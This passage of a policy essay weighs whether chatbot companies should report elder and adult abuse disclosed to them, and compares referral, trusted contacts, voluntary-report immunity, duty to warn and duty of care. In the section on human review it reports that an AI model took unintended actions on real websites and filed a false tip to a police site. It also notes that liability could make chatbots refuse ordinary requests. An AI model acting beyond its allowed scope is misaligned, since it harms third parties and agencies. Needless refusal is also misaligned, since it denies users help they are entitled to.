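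Better evidence is possible. When American regulators allowed brokers to freeze transactions that looked like exploitation, economists compared places with and without the rule and found a fall of about 5% in fraud and personal bankruptcies. Unlike a broker, however, a chatbot company cannot stop the money from leaving and can only report the suspected exploitation to somebody else.

This evidence does not prove that reports are useless, because the studies are few and mostly old, and none follows reported and unreported victims over time. But after more than forty years of reporting laws, very little research supports the assumption behind a new duty, that more reports mean more protection. The case for such a duty has to rest on particular situations, such as conversation B, where the mother cannot ask for help and a visit could clearly change something.

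### Staff, money and the 2024 rule

In 2023, APS programmes in 52 states and territories had 9,040 full-time posts for hotline workers and investigators, according to the Administration for Community Living. That is about one post for every 170 reports that year. Some of these workers also handle child protection. Half of all cases stay open for more than 43 days.

States estimated that they spent $480 million on APS in 2022 from all sources, or about $350 per report received. Congress has provided $30 million a year for elder justice and APS since 2023. During the pandemic it also provided $376 million in one-off funding, and states used their shares to hire staff. When that money ran out, the number of APS employees in Vermont fell from 29 to 21, according to Vermont DAIL's *Adult Protective Services Annual Report* (2026). In Virginia, pandemic funding also ended while reports and substantiated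 cases kept rising, according to Virginia DARS's *SFY 2024 Annual Report*.

The federal rule of 2024 adds to what these agencies must do. By May 2028, besides meeting its deadlines for responding to reports, states must:

- submit a plan for federal approval at least every five years
- send in performance data every year
- adopt policies on conflicts of interest
- work with the police, Medicaid agencies and long-term care ombudsmen

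Virginia calls these standards a "floor" that states may exceed. The deadlines, including those for urgent reports, stay the same however many reports an agency receives. A company's software could also use the required online reporting method at any hour.

### A worked example

Nobody has published how many older people disclose abuse to a chatbot, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million older users in the United States each month, and 0.5% of them (50,000) disclose abuse. Suppose also that a detection system identifies 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of the other older users.

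The system finds 45,000 real disclosures and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 99,500 people, which is 1% of the 9.95 million who disclosed nothing, so only about 31% of its flags are correct. If the developers cut the false-flag rate to 0.1%, about 82% would be correct.

| Each month | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| False flags | 99,500 | 9,950 |
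| All flags | 144,500 | 54,950 |
| Share that are right | 31% | 82% |
| Flags as a share of current APS reports | 113% | 43% |

The last row compares the flags with the monthly average of about 127,600 reports that APS received in 2023. At the higher error rate, the company would more than double the national intake by itself if it forwarded every flag.

Even a perfect filter that sent only the 45,000 true disclosures would add 35% to the reports APS receives. At average 2022 spending, handling them would cost about $187 million a year, more than six times the dedicated federal funding. The real increase might be smaller, because APS already knows some of these people and others would be reported month after month.

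The results depend heavily on how many people disclose abuse. If only 0.05% of users did, about 31% of the better filter's flags would be correct, no better than the worse filter in the table. The original 0.5% may be too high. Kohn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 11% of older people living in the community, without substantial cognitive impairment, had experienced abuse in the past year. Among 10 million users, that would be 1.1 million people. A rate of 0.5% would mean 50,000 different people disclosing abuse each month, so more than half of those victims would have to tell the same chatbot within a year.

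A true flag also means only that someone described abuse. If APS accepted and substantiated the 45,000 true flags at its present rates, it would confirm about 9,000 cases a month. Finding that many people is the best argument for sending the reports, but at the higher error rate APS would have to sort through 144,500 flags to do it.

The company could do that sorting instead. If each flag took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 170 full-time reviewers. A large AI company could afford them far more easily than Vermont could replace eight workers. Reviewers would remove many obvious mistakes, such as a flagged question about a film's plot, but they often could not tell whether a plausible account was true.

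A company may send more reports than past experience with human reporters would suggest. Prosecutions for failing to report are rare. A study of Iowa found four charges in about a decade, of which three were dismissed and one ended in a fine. Kohn and colleagues suggest that professionals may routinely stay silent when they think a report would do harm, even if the law requires one. A company with a compliance department and millions of stored conversations would be less likely to risk staying silent, and would probably report whenever the written criteria applied.

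### The precedent of child abuse material

The American system for reporting child sexual abuse material shows what can happen when online companies report on a large scale. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues that documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police forces. Many reports lacked the details investigators need to identify a suspect or decide which cases are urgent. A report that led to a child still being abused could look the same as one that led nowhere.

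Adult safeguarding would probably fare worse, because a report about conversation A would contain only a sentence about a bank card, with no image as evidence. APS intake workers ask who the victim and the suspected abuser are, where the harm happened and what kind it was. The company often could not tell them. Workers would still have to spend time on each unusable report before rejecting it.

The company would also need to know where to send the report. Reports of child abuse material go to one national clearinghouse, but there are 56 APS programmes, more than four-fifths of which take reports through a statewide or combined hotline. A clearinghouse for adults could check reports and send them to the right programme, but social workers would still have to make the visits.

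Poor reports would be easier to correct if companies published how often their reports were wrong. According to work that Cheon and colleagues summarise, AI companies mostly do not disclose how many police referrals they make or how often these are mistaken. An agency could at least tell a company which reports it had rejected and why, so that the company could adjust its system.

### A person between the model and the agency

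A model can also contact an agency when nobody meant it to. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The company took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

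The incident did not involve a system for reporting abuse, so it cannot show how often such a system would make mistakes. But a false report to APS could do more damage than a tip in a spam folder. If a model invented a message saying that a son was starving his mother at a named address, the agency would have to treat it as urgent and could send a worker, perhaps with police, by the next day.

An employee should read and approve every report before it leaves the company, and the model should not be able to file one itself. The employee should also give the agency her name and telephone number, because an intake worker who receives a vague report will first want to ask questions about it.

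## Alternatives to a general reporting duty

A legislature that wants chatbot conversations to lead to help has alternatives to a general reporting duty. It could require the chatbot to refer users to a service, let users name a person for the company to contact, protect companies that report voluntarily, or impose a duty to warn or a duty of care. Most of these would send protective agencies far fewer reports than a general duty would.

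| Design | Who acts | Trigger | Who is told | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The chatbot | Signs of abuse, neglect or danger | Only the user | Whether to contact the service |
| Trusted contact | The company, after human review | A serious concern of a kind the user agreed to in advance | The person the user named | Whether to name someone, and whom |
| Protected voluntary report | A trained employee | Suspected abuse or exploitation | APS, a regulator or the police | Nothing, unless the law requires consent |
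| Duty to warn | The company, after human review | A serious threat to someone | The person in danger or the police | Nothing |
| Duty of care | The company, when it designs and runs the product | Foreseeable harm | Usually nobody | Depends on the safeguards |

### Referral by the chatbot

Referral intrudes least on the user because the company tells nobody else. The mental health system that Areias and colleagues tested shows how it can work. A small classifier reads each message together with the conversation so far. If it flags a danger, a second model checks whether the danger is current and rules out figures of speech and accounts of the past. If the second model confirms the danger, the system adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt before the chatbot replies.

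Under those instructions, the chatbot should respond to abuse or neglect of a vulnerable person by putting that person's safety first and providing safeguarding information. If the user is the victim, the chatbot should encourage her to contact a crisis line and, where appropriate, protective services. If the danger is immediate, it should direct her to emergency services. It should not try to establish whether abuse has happened.

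Psychologists compared replies with and without the system. The estimated chance of an appropriate response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. But these figures combine self-harm with every kind of harm to others, so they do not show how well the system handles abuse. Only 23 of the 200 simulated users were over 65. The psychologists rated replies only in conversations they considered dangerous, so the study cannot show how often the system would send someone to a crisis line unnecessarily.

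The rule against investigating is sensible because a chatbot that interrogates a frightened woman could suggest answers to her, but it should still allow an open question. Under the instructions for harm to others, the chatbot may ask whether a danger is current, provided it does not press for names, places or dates.

A referral also has to name the right service. The instructions give the 988 crisis line as an example, but that line would be little use to a woman worried about her bank card. In the United States, the chatbot could give her the number for the Justice Department's elder fraud hotline or the Eldercare Locator, a federally funded service that directs callers to local agencies. In England, it could direct her to her council's adult social care team.

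Companies do not yet reliably make even simpler referrals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites an October test in which ChatGPT for Teens did not consistently direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

A referral can be dangerous if the abuser reads the user's messages. The chatbot should therefore ask whether anyone else uses the account before it gives advice about elder abuse. Besides giving a phone number, it could draft a report for the user to correct and send. But it cannot help someone who will not act, or a victim who is not in the conversation.

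### Trusted contacts at American brokers

Since 2018, American brokerage firms have had to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult they may contact about a customer's account. The requirement is in *4512. Customer Account Information*, a rule issued by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Firms must tell the customer in writing that they may share account information with this person to address possible financial exploitation, or to confirm the customer's contact details, health or legal representative. A customer who declines to name anyone can still open an account, and a trusted contact gains no power over the money.

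Brokers can also stop a suspicious payment while they make enquiries. Under Rule 2165, as amended in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022), a firm may place a temporary hold if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer or will try to. The customer must be 65 or older, or have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Within two business days, the firm must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account. The hold can last up to 25 business days, or 55 if the firm has reported the matter to a state agency or a court.

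Firms complain that a 55-day hold is often too short. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), APS and other authorities have often not finished investigating by then, and some do not respond when firms ask for updates. In August 2026, FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to allow longer holds in limited circumstances. It also proposed a delay of up to ten business days for customers of any age when a firm reasonably believes there is fraud.

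Many customers never name a trusted contact. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42% of investors said they had authorised one, up from 38% in 2021. About half of the rest were willing to. Some customers may not understand what they are agreeing to. NASAA (2026), an association of securities regulators, cites inspection findings that some firms had not explained in writing when they might call the contact.

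### Trusted Contact in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a version for chatbots in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact directly. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason, without quoting the chat, and asks them to check in on the user.

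The feature does not cover abuse, neglect or exploitation by someone else. It may have narrowed since its launch, because OpenAI's later help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers to suicide but no longer to self-harm in general.

The feature has two advantages as a model for safeguarding. The user consents in advance, when she is well enough to think about the choice, and that consent should satisfy the Stored Communications Act. She also learns of a possible notification before it goes out, which OpenAI does not promise when it refers a user to the police.

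The feature helps only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its writer, her editor and several other users she asked had never seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague opened a new account and was not told about it either. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations and that adoption was good, but gave no figures.

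This was an informal test by a few journalists, but it shows an obvious weakness in a feature that users have to find in the settings. The lack of a voice version matters especially for older people who have trouble typing. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. A legislature could require this by copying the brokers' rule, under which the firm must ask but the customer can refuse.

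### When the contact is the abuser

The woman in conversation A might well name her nephew, since he is close to her and already handles her money. If the company then alerted him to possible exploitation, he would learn that she had talked about him. He could take away her phone or press her to say she had been confused.

FINRA partly addresses this problem for brokers by letting a firm withhold notice from a trusted contact whom it reasonably suspects of exploiting the customer, while it investigates. But the firm can see where the money is going, and a chatbot reviewer may have only a first name and a mention of a nephew. OpenAI also allows only one contact per account, so there would be no other contact to notify.

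An abusive relative could misuse even a suicide alert. A nephew who learns that his aunt has discussed suicide could argue that she is unfit to manage her own affairs.

A safer version would let users name at least two people and choose which concerns each may hear about. The company would never alert anyone who, judging from the conversation, may be causing the harm. It would also ask the user from time to time, in private, whether she wants to change her choices. Isolated people may have nobody suitable to name, so users could also name an organisation, such as an advocacy charity that has agreed to take calls. FINRA does not allow this for brokers' customers, who can name a lawyer but not a law firm.

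### Protecting companies that report voluntarily

The US Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial firms that report exploitation but does not require them to report it. It covers banks, credit unions, brokers, investment advisers and insurers. If they report the suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or older to APS, the police or a financial regulator, the customer cannot successfully sue them over the disclosure. The employee who reports must act in good faith and with reasonable care.

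The protection applies only if staff have been trained in how to recognise and report exploitation, and in why they should respect customers' privacy. The customer has no say in whether the firm reports.

We know much more about how many reports financial firms make than about what the reports achieve. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, firms sent the Treasury's financial crime unit 63,500 suspicious activity reports about elder exploitation in 2017, four times as many as in 2013. Firms said in fewer than a third of these reports that they had also told APS, the police or another authority, so many victims may never have heard from a social worker. In the year to June 2023, the Treasury unit received about 155,000 such reports, linked to $27 billion in suspicious activity. These figures don't show how much money victims recovered, or whether the Act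 caused the increase.

The evidence for the training is better. In a six-month trial of a course designed by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, Virginia Tech researchers found that trained bank staff saved customers 16 times as much money as untrained staff. Training would probably achieve less for chat reviewers because, unlike bank staff, they cannot question a customer in person during a withdrawal.

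A similar immunity law for AI providers would remove one reason for a company to stay silent when its reviewer believes someone is in danger. Congress would have to pass it, because a state cannot lift the federal ban on disclosing stored communications. It should allow reports to APS as well as the police. However, the law would give companies no reason to look for abuse, and a company whose staff never read conversations would have no use for the immunity.

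Immunity could also encourage careless reports. The reasonable-care requirement guards against this only if it specifies steps, such as reading the whole conversation and considering whether the adult has refused help. California already requires FINRA-regulated brokers and other financial firms to report, so voluntary and compulsory systems can coexist.

### Fair treatment without reports

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects vulnerable customers mainly through rules on how firms treat them. Since 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. FCA guidance defines vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Illness, bereavement, debt or poor digital skills can make someone vulnerable, sometimes temporarily.

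A bank might respond by giving a recently widowed customer more time to decide, or explaining a product more simply. The rules do not require the bank to tell the council. The FCA can fine a firm that breaks the rules, and customers can take complaints to an ombudsman, though they cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself.

A rule about the company's own conduct would suit the case of a lonely man who spends his savings on virtual gifts for a companion chatbot. The company could cap his purchases, offer refunds and stop the persona from sounding hurt when he hesitates, all without telling anyone about his conversations. It could apply these safeguards to every user, so it would not have to guess who is frail. But such a rule would not protect users from relatives who steal from them or lock them in.

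### A duty to warn

Lior starts *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill her. The therapist told campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

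In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has good reason to believe a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. This might mean warning the person or telling the police. The court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, because American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from each other. Most states now recognise some version of the duty.

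In 2026 Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposed a narrow duty for AI companies. It would apply only after software had flagged a user's behaviour and a human had reviewed it, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. She thinks such a duty may be easier to justify than the one on therapists, who are bound by strict confidentiality.

That comparison understates the legal obstacle. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the company could call the police in an emergency, as Poddar's therapist did, but might break federal law by sending Poddar's messages to Tarasoff.

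Lior acknowledges that even clinicians find violence hard to predict, that many users name no target, and that companies might monitor less to avoid triggering the duty. The duty she proposes, like one copied from California's bank rule, would need a minimum level of human review.

The effect of therapists' duty to warn is also disputed. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped talking about violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One study comparing states does not settle the matter, but a reporting duty for chatbots could have a similar effect.

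The main problem with a duty limited to threats is that abuse and neglect of adults often involve no threat. A legislature could extend the duty to any serious danger to an identifiable person and let companies meet it by contacting adult protective services. That would cover some cases of confinement and severe neglect, but the more dangers the duty covered, the closer it would come to a general reporting duty.

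### A duty of care

A duty of care would require companies to design and run their products to prevent foreseeable harm, before anyone needs to be warned. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) wants Congress to impose such a duty to protect children, and cites the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as signs of congressional support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, where she directs policy, also wants companies to evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results.

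Nonnecke rejects the criticism that such a duty would stifle innovation, and argues that safety rules did not destroy the car or toy industries. In response to worries about start-ups, she says the law asks only for reasonable care, so a court would probably expect less from a small company than from a large one. The car comparison is only partly convincing, because car makers can test a seat belt against a technical standard, whereas "reasonable care" in a conversation about a bank card is much vaguer. A vague duty may also burden small companies more, because they have fewer lawyers to interpret it.

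Neither proposal covers adults. If the duty were extended to them, a company afraid of liability might refuse to discuss insulin with a disabled man or send every older user to a helpline. That would leave adults with less information for making their own choices, a concern that hardly arises with young children.

Published tests could make the duty more precise. A regulator could require companies to show how their chatbots respond to older and disabled users in realistic conversations, and count both missed dangers and needless refusals as failures. The tests would not require any new monitoring of users.

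### Which design helps in each conversation

Referral suits the woman in conversation A best. The chatbot can explain how to get a replacement card and offer the number of her bank or a fraud hotline. She can act on this without telling her nephew or a social worker. A trusted contact could also help if she had chosen a friend and agreed to alerts about money. Under a voluntary reporting law, the provider should not report her situation unless she describes fear or pressure.

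In conversation B, the chatbot should tell the son that his mother could die in a fire and direct him to day care or other help for carers. He may accept, since he raised the problem himself. But he owns the account and chooses the trusted contact, so neither of these designs protects his mother if he refuses. A trained reviewer with legal protection could report the danger to APS. A duty to warn limited to threats of violence would probably not apply, because he has not threatened her.

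A trusted contact could be the quickest help for the man in conversation C, because a sister with a key might reach him within the hour. But he would need to have named her before he stopped his insulin, and the company would need to extend its alerts beyond suicide to life-threatening self-neglect. If he has nobody to name, he depends on the chatbot to recognise a medical emergency and urge him to call an ambulance. A duty of care could require the company to test whether the chatbot does this before releasing it. If a reviewer has to call for him, legal protection would make it easier to do so in time.
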